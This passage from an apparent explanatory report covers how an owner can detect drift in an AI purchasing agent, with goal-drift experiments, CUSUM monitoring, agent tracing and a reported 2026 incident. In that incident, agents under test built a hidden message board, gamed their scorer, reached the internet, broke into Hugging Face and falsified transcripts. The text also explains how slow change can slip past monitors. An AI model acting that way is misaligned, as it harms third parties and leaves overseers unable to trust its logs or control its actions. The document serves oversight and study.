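Replaying cases can miss a change in the model if the replay uses different settings from real use. Kaplan trained two small open models on medical advice, varied how much of it was subtly harmful, and then asked unrelated questions, such as whether the model would accept being shut down. Llama 3.1 8B's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, seemed unaffected until the share passed three quarters, but the same trained model also shifted steadily when its reasoning was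 switched off. The owner should therefore replay cases at every reasoning setting the agent uses, since a vendor may shorten the reasoning to save money. The shifts were also concentrated in certain kinds of question, so a single overall score would have missed them. Kaplan induced these shifts deliberately, and a vendor's routine update may have much smaller effects.

### Lost rules, new prices and failures of ability

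A standing rule can disappear without anyone editing it if the scaffold leaves it out when compacting a long history. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports that agents never broke their limits when they had the full history or a shortened one that kept the rules. When the shortened history omitted the rules, the violation rate was 87%. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes how an attacker could steer the compaction to drop a rule. To check for a lost rule, the owner can replay the shortened history with the rule added at the end. If the old behaviour returns, the agent had probably lost the rule rather than abandoned it.

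*DriftGuard* (2026) divides the changes caused by notes in an agent's memory into action drift, a change in the agent's next step, and outcome drift, a change in what follows from that step. A note might lead the purchasing agent to use another tool, name another supplier or skip a request for a quote. If the agent now asks supplier C before supplier B but buys the same part at the same price, that is action drift without outcome drift, and the owner probably doesn't need to intervene.

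Economists have a test that can distinguish a change in preferences from a response to new prices, without a replay. Suppose that in January gaskets from suppliers A and B cost $10 each, and the agent buys 5 from A and 20 from B for $250. In February A raises its price to $12, and the agent buys 20 from A and 5 from B for $290. It could have bought January's basket again for only $260. In January, it could also have bought February's basket for the same $250 it spent. No fixed ranking of baskets in which more is better fits both choices. If A had instead cut its price to $8, February's basket would have cost $210 and January's $240, so the lower price alone could explain the switch.

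*Utility Change Point Detection in Online Social Media* (Aprem and Krishnamurthy, 2016) extends this test to find the date of a change. The method looks for a date where one set of preferences explains every earlier choice, and the same preferences plus a fixed bonus for certain goods explain every later one. It doesn't need a formula for the preferences, but prices must vary enough to expose a contradiction. Real choices contain mistakes, so a single contradiction in the agent's orders is weak evidence of a change.

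An agent that lacks the ability to do its task often behaves less consistently than one whose preferences have changed. In Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, runs can exceed 20 million tokens. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports that capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a loop of confused behaviour and rarely recovered. These breakdowns were not clearly connected to how full the model's context was. The actions of an agent in this state tend not to serve any goal well. If the purchasing agent orders the same seal four times and then emails the supplier about a delivery that has already arrived, the owner has little reason to suspect a hidden preference.

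Even after these checks, a consistent new pattern in the agent's behavior may be a sensible response to the work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that testers have no accepted criterion for telling goal drift from acceptable adaptation. If the agent pays more for speed in a month of urgent repairs, the owner has to decide whether the extra spending still serves the assigned goal. The decision is easier if the owner wrote down beforehand how much a day saved is worth.

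### Experiments on goal drift

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in a simulated investment firm. Each agent had instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. At each three-month step, the agent received new prices and could buy or sell shares. It also received news and emails that favoured the other goal, though none contained an instruction to switch. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs in each condition.

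Arike and colleagues measured drift through action by the fraction of available money that the agent invested in stocks that suited its goal. The drift score was this fraction in a run without pressure minus the fraction in a run with pressure, so 80% and 60% gave a score of 0.2. When the goal was stated plainly, scores after 30 steps ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. A more emphatic instruction reduced drift significantly in every case.

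A different task measured drift through inaction. For up to 64 steps, the agent pursued profit as a temporary means of reducing emissions later. It then had ten steps to return to its main goal. The score was the proportion of its portfolio still in high-emission stocks at the end, compared with a run that had no temporary phase. Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, almost always bought the right stocks after the switch but increasingly failed to sell the wrong ones as the temporary phase grew longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs and drifted only slightly through inaction, even after more than 90,000 tokens.

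The purchasing agent could drift through inaction in the same way. Suppose the owner tells it to move the firm's gasket orders from supplier A to supplier C. The agent places every new order with C but leaves a standing monthly order with A running. A log of its new decisions would show no problem, so the owner also has to check what the agent has left in place.

To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length. The agents mostly drifted much less, so distance from the original instruction explained little of the drift. When they instead filled the history with examples of the agent answering in meaningless sentences, drift grew with the number of examples. This suggests that the agents were partly copying their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.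 The agents did not seem to hide the change. When asked for their goal at the end, the models that had drifted most were also the most likely to state the wrong one. Asking an agent for its goal is therefore an easy way to check for this kind of drift, although an agent with a hidden objective could repeat its instructions instead.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the investment task with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They scored the agent's current portfolio:

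drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right shares − money in the wrong shares) / total money.

An agent with 70% in the right shares and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3 and can return to zero by selling the wrong ones. Over 30 steps under pressure, all the newer models stayed at or near zero.

The newer models then received the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and continued it for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further. Only the two GPT-5 models consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version with a temporary goal lasting 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money correctly, but did not sell what GPT-4o mini had bought.

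If a vendor installs a better model but keeps the old memory, the new model may continue the old one's habits. Replaying cases with the memory erased would show whether it does. A change of goal may also not take effect immediately. When Menon and colleagues replaced a profit goal with an emissions goal after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the profit goal.

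Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5 mini recovered fully only when it was told explicitly that the budget included shares it already held. The results also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first despite pressure to go by medical need, most models recovered much better from an inherited history. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue may be easier than managing a portfolio.

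Coding agents drifted in a more realistic setting. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 a sequence of 12 programming tasks, with ten runs per condition. The agents had a standing instruction to favour one value over another, such as speed over security, while the code contained comments in favour of the opposite. A program searched the finished code for signs that the agent had broken the instruction.

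When the instruction favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini's violations of the instruction rose to 100% of runs by the ninth task. Haiku and Grok rarely violated it. When the values were reversed, all three models showed little drift. But only Grok followed comments urging it to export personal data without anonymising it. Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents more readily abandon an instruction that conflicts with values they acquired in training. They tested only three pairs of values, all related to safety, so agents may behave differently when the trade-off is between, for example, price and delivery time.

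They also used a second model to judge whether each violation was deliberate. In one condition without persuasive comments, violations increased over time but the judge did not find that the agents had planned them, so the agents may have lacked the ability to comply. The purchasing agent's owner can apply the same distinction. If supplier A keeps warning in its quotes that cheap bearings injure mechanics, and the agent starts citing this when it pays more, the owner should check the suppliers' quotes before blaming a new model.

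An agent can also fall short by stopping too soon. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to collect a set number of valid items and used a separate program to count them. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 completed many tasks that required 50 items, but only three of nine in each condition that required 100. Each step looked reasonable, so checking steps one at a time would not have revealed the shortfall. The firm should compare the agent's orders with the workshop's list of needed parts.

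### The cumulative-sum test

These experiments had a known starting point, but an owner has to notice a change in a continuous stream of decisions. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, does this with a running score. As Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, explain, the score after decision n is

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ln[f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ)]).

Here f₀(x) is the probability of decision x before the change and f₁(x) is its probability afterwards. Decisions that are more likely after the change raise the score, and the others lower it. An alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold.

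At the invented firm, the agent places 10% of its orders with the most expensive supplier before the change and 25% after it. Each order with that supplier adds ln(0.25/0.10) ≈ 0.92 to the score, and each other order subtracts 0.18, because ln(0.75/0.90) ≈ −0.18. Suppose the score is zero and the agent places one order with the most expensive supplier, then two with cheaper ones, then another with the most expensive. The scores after these four orders are 0.92, 0.74, 0.56 and 1.48.

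The score never falls below zero, so a long period of good behaviour can't delay the detection of a later change. Without this floor, a normal year of 2,400 orders would bring the score down to about −170. If the agent then changed, the score would take almost 1,900 more orders just to return to zero.

After the change, the score rises on average by

0.25 × 0.916 − 0.75 × 0.182 ≈ 0.092 per order.

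With a threshold of 4.6, the alarm therefore comes after roughly 4.6/0.092 = 50 orders, or about a week. By then the agent will have placed seven or eight more orders with the most expensive supplier than it would have at its old rate. An owner who looked only at monthly totals could wait up to 200 orders. Reynolds and Stoumbos found that a CUSUM on individual yes-or-no results detects a change substantially faster than the traditional method of grouping the results into samples.

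The threshold also determines how often the alarm sounds when nothing has changed. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the average time to a false alarm is at least e^h decisions for a threshold of h. A threshold of 4.6 therefore guarantees an average of at least 100 orders before a false alarm, although with these shares the actual average is roughly 2,000 orders, or ten months. Doubling the threshold to 9.2 raises the guaranteed minimum to 10,000 orders and the delay in detecting a real change to about 100 orders.

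No other test can do much better when false alarms must be rare. The average rise of 0.092 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence of the change each decision gives on average. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) states the classical result that the delay can't be much less than ln γ divided by this divergence if false alarms are to come no more than once in γ decisions on average. Smaller changes therefore take far longer to detect. If the share rises only from 10% to 15%, a test designed for that change needs about 375 orders for its score to reach 4.6. The test designed for 25% may take much longer, because its score tends to rise only when more than about one order in six goes to the most expensive supplier. The owner should design the test for the smallest change that would matter to the firm.

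Incomplete logs also delay the alarm. If the scaffold logs a random tenth of orders, the alarm still needs about 50 logged orders, but the agent will have placed about 500 by then. This takes two and a half months, during which about 75 extra orders go to the most expensive supplier. There are also a tenth as many false alarms per month, so the owner can lower the threshold to partly reduce the delay.

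The calculation assumes that decisions are independent. If one pump repair needs five parts and only A stocks them, the test counts five pieces of evidence when there is only one. The owner can reduce this problem by scoring each repair instead of each order. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for a change in how each result depends on those before it, which is more accurate but harder to set up.

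A shortage at B can also set off the alarm, even if the agent's goal hasn't changed. Hospitals face a similar problem when monitoring deaths after surgery, because some patients are sicker than others. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a risk-adjusted CUSUM that gives each patient a separate expected risk. The firm could likewise use the quotes and stock levels for each order to estimate how likely the agent would previously have been to choose the most expensive supplier. An order to A when only A has the part would then hardly change the score. An alarm would be stronger evidence that the agent had changed, and the owner could begin the replays.

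### Changes that stay invisible

The test needs a baseline, and the owner has to decide whether to update it. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared fixed and updated baselines in a simulation where agents exchanged answers to questions, and some of the correct answers changed over time. With a fixed baseline, the monitor repeatedly raised false alarms as the agents learned new facts. Recalculating the baseline from the latest 200 steps avoided most of these alarms. But when the researchers made one agent give planted answers, the monitor with the updated baseline caught the change only if it was fast. It clearly detected a rise to 75% planted answers over 10 steps, but when the same rise took 800 steps, the monitor's limits moved with the agent's behaviour, which stayed mostly within them.

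Helm and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, an agent that changes slowly enough can stay undetected by any monitor of this kind. A CUSUM has the same weakness if its baseline comes from recent data. Helm and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that no monitor can both ignore legitimate learning and catch every slow change.

Suppose the share of orders that the purchasing agent sends to its most expensive supplier rises by one percentage point a month, and the owner compares each month's share with the average of the previous three months. Each month's share will be about two points above that average, but chance alone typically moves the monthly share by two or three points. After two years the share will have risen from 10% to 34%, probably without triggering a clear alarm.

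The owner can save cases from the first month, replay them every quarter, and compare the agent's answers with the original ones. The prices in these cases never change, so ordinary market movements can't cause an alarm. The agent may still choose differently for a good reason, for example because it has learned that C's seals leak. The owner then has to judge that reason instead of letting the new choice automatically become part of the baseline.

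Some changes don't show in the agent's choices. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that still approves 73% of credit applications but now for different reasons, which someone could exploit with a new kind of application. It proposes also monitoring the agent's written reasoning, but accepts that this is only an indirect sign of how the agent decides.

The same could happen at the invented firm if A is the cheapest supplier all summer and the agent begins to favour it. Like the ordinary bearing orders, each purchase is equally likely under either goal, so a test for that change adds ln 1 = 0 each time and its score stays at zero. The owner would learn of the new preference when A raised its prices, or earlier from a test order.

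## Reading the network of agents and services around it

The suppliers in the invented example may use their own agents. If supplier A's sales system reads the firm's order history and decides what discount to offer, the purchasing agent is dealing with another agent. A change in the supplier's agent can alter the firm's orders even when nothing changes on the owner's side. The owner can map these relations as a graph, with a node for each party and a link for each contact between two parties.

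### Drawing the graph from a log

The owner first has to decide what counts as a node in the graph. The purchasing agent's log contains quote requests to A, B and C, messages to staff, calls to a currency converter and reads of a shared folder. Although the folder isn't an agent, it belongs in the graph if anyone else writes to it, because two agents can exchange information through a file without messaging each other. An owner who only wants to know who could influence prices might leave out utilities such as the currency converter.

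The owner also needs a rule for links that sets which contacts count (messages, payments, files), how many of them make a link, and over what period. If one contact in a year is enough, nearly everything is connected, but supplier C may drop out of the graph in a quiet month if the rule requires weekly contact. Drawing one graph a month under a fixed rule at least lets the owner compare the graphs.

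A graph drawn from one agent's log is always a star with that agent in the middle, because the log doesn't record what passes between the others. The links in the star may also be wrong, because the log records an address or a login, and neither identifies an agent. Quotes from B's address could come from an agent, an employee, or two agents that take turns. If A and B have hired the same sales agent from an outside company, the three suppliers' addresses lead to only two agents. An agent may also delegate work to a sub-agent, and Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Visibility into AI Agents* that there were no methods for determining when an agent had created one.

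### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues assess three measures that would make agents easier to trace. One is an agent identifier, a label on an agent's outputs, such as a header on its requests to a website. Its designer must decide which outputs carry it, who can see it, and whether it identifies a particular agent or only shows that some agent is involved. The owner of the purchasing agent could learn whether A and B share an agent only if the labels identify particular agents. Such labels may also need cryptography to prove where an agent comes from.

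An identifier can lead to an agent card, which might describe the agent's underlying model, tools, permissions and goals, and the people and companies behind it. A supplier could then refuse requests from agents that don't meet its security standards, and an investigator would know whom to ask about a bad order.

Real-time monitoring checks activity as it happens and can stop it. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools, and it doesn't require anyone to store the data. A monitor can combine activity from several agents, which is useful when each one looks harmless by itself. Activity logs store inputs and outputs for later investigation. Both the deployer (here, the company that runs the agent) and the providers of the agent's tools can keep logs. Logs may have to outlast the agent, because some harm appears late and a new agent with the same memory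 may continue the old one's work.

| Measure | What it could tell the invented firm | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Whether A's and B's quotes come from one agent | An agent whose operator leaves the label off |
| Real-time monitoring | That the purchasing agent has just contacted an unknown address | A slow change that breaks no rule |
| Activity log | Which contacts came before a bad order | Contacts between suppliers, unless they share their logs |

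The more informative these measures are, the more they intrude on privacy. If agents take over much of what people do, records about agents will also reveal information about people. An agent card may name the user, and the log of an agent that reads a shared folder may contain personal data about anyone mentioned there. Chan and colleagues warn that governments or deployers could abuse such records for surveillance, which is easier when the activity of many agents passes through a few companies. They suggest collecting detailed data only where the risk justifies it, and giving investigators totals or anonymous records unless the investigators can show that they need names. Suppliers would also have a commercial reason to object, since a log of how A sets its prices would be valuable to B.

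By late 2026, companies had adopted these measures unevenly. Many products, such as Claude Code, include monitoring and logging, though a large minority of the agents in Staufer and colleagues' survey offered customers almost no monitoring. Identification between companies is less developed. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure that other controls depend on. The invented firm could ask A, B and C to label their agents' messages, but it would largely have to trust the labels.

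### Degree and betweenness

The degree of a node is the number of links it has. Its betweenness, in the simplest case, is the number of pairs of other nodes that are connected through it. The purchasing agent has links to the agents of A, B and C, so its degree is 3. If those agents have no other links, the pairs A–B, A–C and B–C are connected only through the purchasing agent, so its betweenness is also 3.

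If A's and B's agents start to exchange messages directly, the purchasing agent then lies between only two pairs, A–C and B–C. Its own log still shows three links, so the owner misses the change. A and B can now compare what the firm has offered each of them, which may weaken the firm's position in every negotiation.

Two nodes may also have several equally short routes between them. The usual formula then divides the credit:

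betweenness of v = Σ σ(s, t, v) / σ(s, t).

The sum covers every pair of other nodes s and t. σ(s, t) is the number of shortest routes between them, and σ(s, t, v) is the number of those that pass through v.

For example, A and B might have no direct link but both subscribe to the same price-comparison service. One of the two shortest routes between A and B now runs through the purchasing agent and the other through the service, so this pair counts as 0.5. The pairs A–C and B–C still count as 1 each. The pair formed by C and the service also counts as 1, because both of its shortest routes pass through the purchasing agent. The total rises from 3 to 3.5, even though A and B can now reach each other without the purchasing agent. Dividing by the number of pairs avoids this misleading rise. The agent's share falls from 100% (3 of 3 pairs) to 58% (3.5 of 6).

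Betweenness counts the routes information could take, whether or not any information takes them. The purchasing agent lies between A and C even if it never mentions C's prices to A. The owner can read the agent's messages to check whether it has mentioned them, but can't calculate the agent's true betweenness without knowing which suppliers are linked to each other.

### Who depends on whom

The number of messages two parties exchange is a poor measure of the power one has over the other. In 1962 the sociologist Richard Emerson equated one party's power over another with the other's dependence on it. People depend more on a supplier the more they want what it controls and the harder that is to get elsewhere.

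Cristiano Castelfranchi and his colleagues applied this idea to artificial agents in the early 1990s. In their account, one agent depends on another if it has a goal that requires an action it cannot perform but the other can. This may be true even if neither agent knows it. Jaime Sichman, Rosaria Conte and others developed the idea into dependence networks, which show who needs whom, for which action and for which goal. These networks distinguish needing any one of several agents from needing all of them.

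Suppose the purchasing agent exchanges 160 messages a month with supplier A about seals and four with supplier C about motors. In a graph of messages, A looks far more important. But if A's agent stopped answering, the firm could buy the same seals from supplier B, whereas only C stocks the motors, so the workshop could no longer replace them if C's agent stopped answering.

A dependence network can also include parties the agent has never contacted. Suppose two suppliers, A and B, each fail to deliver seals in 5% of weeks. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same week 0.25% of the time, or about once in eight years. But if both draw their seals from the same warehouse and every failure starts there, the firm goes without seals in 5% of weeks. The warehouse doesn't appear in the purchasing agent's log, so a message graph would make A and B look like safe alternatives to each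 other.

Dependence can be mutual. If the firm buys 40% of C's motors, C has a strong reason to keep the firm happy, so it has less power over the firm than the shortage of other sellers suggests. Inside the firm, the mechanics depend on the purchasing agent as long as nobody else can place an order. Giving the mechanics a company credit card would reduce the agent's power over them without changing its permissions or messages.

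However, an owner can't draw this network from a log. The option inventory covers what the purchasing agent can do, but the owner also needs to know what everyone else wants, what they can do and what alternatives they have. The owner can easily learn some of this by asking the mechanics, and can also block one supplier for a few days to see which orders fail. Suppliers are unlikely to reveal where their own goods come from, though.

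### Coordinating or merely behaving alike

Chan and colleagues mention correlated price movements as a possible indicator of collusion. But when two sellers' prices rise together, their agents may be coordinating, or each may be reacting to the same event, and it is hard to tell which without knowing what else was happening.

Suppose that over 60 weeks A and B each raised the price of seals in 24. If the increases were unrelated, they would coincide in about 24 × 24/60 ≈ 10 weeks. They actually coincided in 17, which would very rarely happen by chance. However, the price of rubber rose in 30 of those weeks, and each supplier made 22 of its 24 increases then. Two suppliers that reacted separately to the price of rubber would coincide in about

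22 × 22/30 + 2 × 2/30 ≈ 16 weeks,

so 17 is no longer surprising. The owner has to think of rubber first, and some other shared cause may remain. Two agents built on the same model may also make similar choices without any contact.

An experiment can distinguish contact from a shared cause better than more price records can. The owner could give B's agent, and nobody else, an unusual target price such as $287, then see whether A's next quote moves towards it. Rubber prices wouldn't explain such a move. One match could be a coincidence, so the owner would repeat the test with other prices and with the suppliers' roles reversed.

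Christoph Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for coordination by measuring synergy in a group's behaviour. Synergy is information that several agents' choices provide together but none provides alone. For instance, a delivery might go ahead only if exactly one of two agents books a van. If each books one at random half the time, knowing one agent's choice doesn't help predict whether the delivery will go ahead, but knowing both is enough to tell. Agents that do the same thing provide the same information twice, which is redundancy, not synergy.

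In Riedl's experiment, groups of language-model agents played a guessing game without communicating and with only minimal feedback about the group's result. Groups without further instructions showed strong synergy over time but little alignment between agents. Giving each agent a persona produced stable differences between them. When Riedl also told the agents to think about what the others might do, their contributions became complementary and served the common goal. Simulated groups with no coordination could not account for these results.

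The game was artificial, and the method needs many rounds of data on every member of the group, which the owner of a single purchasing agent won't have. But the agents became complementary without exchanging any messages, so the absence of a link between A and B would not prove that their agents act independently.

Testing each agent alone may not help either. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that one can't reliably infer a group's behaviour from its members. They cite experiments in which agents in competitive markets colluded and divided the market between them without explicit instructions, and others in which groups of agents developed strong shared biases that their individual members did not have. Their position paper includes no experiments of its own, and they note that many existing simulations are small or simple compared with a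 real market.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, when agents that should have been isolated from each other began to cooperate. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI ran all the agents and could read their reasoning, so it had far better access than the owner of a rented agent has.

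The main independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on it with a researcher from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and they left over 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack.

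A graph with only agents as nodes might have had no links, because nobody had intended the package store to carry messages. Adding the store as a node gives the graph about 1,200 links, one for each agent that used it, and places the store between all 1,200 × 1,199/2 = 719,400 pairs of those agents. The real network was less tidy because the agents also had some smaller boards. The invented firm's nearest equivalent is its shared folder, where the owner could look for files that no member of staff wrote.

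The timing and number of messages showed that something large and unplanned was happening. Within a few hours of the first message, over 50 agents had sent more than a thousand messages. Traffic peaked on 11 July and fell sharply after many agents' runs ended early the next day. Even counting the messages took some work, because the raw data from the board contained about 1.2 million entries.

To find out what the agents were doing, the investigators had to read the messages, largely with the help of AI models. One agent emerged as a coordinator and, while active, sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Other agents passed its work on, and nine of 30 agents that METR sampled at random had received assignments that traced back to it. A count of its own messages would therefore have understated its influence. When the attack began, over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the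 board quickly joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

The content also showed coordination that similar goals alone would not explain. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, to gather information for the rest. Others acted as recruiters for these experiments, looking for agents with little budget left.

Only the content revealed a motive. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and the agents were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents also believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved each task. OpenAI had not set up this check, but the belief explains why many agents tried to falsify their records.

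Some succeeded, and about 7% of the transcripts that METR examined contained falsified entries. The falsifications it found were all small tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. Agents also gained administrator access to the package store. An owner who relies on logs should therefore keep a copy where the agents can't reach it, and compare an agent's record with those of the services it used.

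The senders were also hard to identify. By design, many of OpenAI's research agents shared a login for the package store, so the login did not show which agent was using it. The agents chose their own names on the board, and METR mistook one of these names for a phase of a project, discovering the error only on its third visit to OpenAI. The investigation took six days on site and about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

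OpenAI's own technical report describes what its staff knew and when. METR did not check this part of the account.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving one another notes during training | No sign that anyone had noticed |
| About 26 May | Used the notes to help them reach the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
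| 27 June | Used a message board during an ExploitGym test | Responders traced an alert to the test and its message board, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 5–6 July | Had already taken control of the package store | Responders took the store offline, but the leaders in charge of incidents did not grasp the board's significance |
| 8–13 July | Started a new board and attacked Hugging Face | The attack went undetected |
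| 19–20 July | The attack had ended | Staff detected suspicious activity, then linked it to Hugging Face |

OpenAI took eight days from the start of the attack to notice suspicious activity. Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Drawing on a conference talk by OpenAI, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

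Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. Better detection alone might not have been enough. A cumulative-sum alarm on the number of entries in the package store might have gone off on 8 July, but the test had continued even after responders saw a message board on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. OpenAI now plans to centralise its incident response and improve its monitoring.

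### Can anyone be responsible for what a network does?

If hundreds of agents contribute to one result, it may be hard to decide who should answer for it. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, go further and claim to prove that it is sometimes impossible. Their theorem concerns loops in which people and AI agents influence one another, and it sets four conditions for dividing up responsibility for a result:

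1. Only those who affected the result bear any responsibility.
2. Nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the result.
3. At least one party has more than a trivial share.
4. The shares add up to 1.

They measure an agent's autonomy, Λ, by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how far it forms its beliefs independently. According to the theorem, no member of a loop can foresee certain results with a probability above 1 − Λ, where Λ belongs to the least autonomous agent in the loop. In a loop of n members, the shares can then add up to at most n(1 − Λ). This is less than 1, and so breaks the fourth condition, whenever

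Λ > 1 − 1/n.

The owner and the purchasing agent form a loop of two, so the threshold is 0.5. If the agent scores 0.8 for acting outside approval and 0.7 for independent beliefs, Λ is 0.56, which is above the threshold. The shares can then add up to no more than 2 × 0.44 = 0.88, so at least 12% of the responsibility for a month of bad orders, for example, belongs to nobody.

The arithmetic is right, but several of the assumptions are doubtful. The theorem needs a result that nobody outside the loop can affect, because outsiders could otherwise take the missing 12%. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that the combined actions of a loop's members are always such a result, but the members may react to outsiders. Supplier C isn't in the loop between the owner and the purchasing agent, yet a lower quote from C can change what the agent orders. In the paper's own hospital example, a program that allocates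 resources also influences the treatment program from outside the loop.

The theorem's limit on foresight also seems wrong, because it leaves out how often the result occurs anyway, which an inequality in the paper's appendix includes. If 95% of the firm's orders arrive on time whatever the agent does, the owner can foresee an on-time delivery with 95% probability, but the theorem would put the limit at 44%.

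The second condition causes difficulties even when no AI is involved. A driver who runs a red light may have only a 1% chance of hitting someone. If the driver does hit someone, the condition limits their share of the responsibility to 1%, and if nobody else contributed, the other 99% belongs to no one. Few people would accept this. The paper claims that shares can always be assigned where no loop connects people and AI agents, but this example has no such loop and still breaks the fourth condition.

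Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated groups and found no exceptions, but none were possible because they calculated both the threshold and the unassigned share from the theorem's formulas. They acknowledge that the experiments check only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

They also accept that the impossibility disappears if responsibility can belong to a group as a whole. Group responsibility is already common in business. If a repair is late, the pump firm can apologise and compensate the customer without first deciding how much of the delay was the owner's fault and how much was the agent's. The firm will still want to know whether to change the agent's instructions or its own habits, but it can investigate that without making the shares of responsibility add up to 1.
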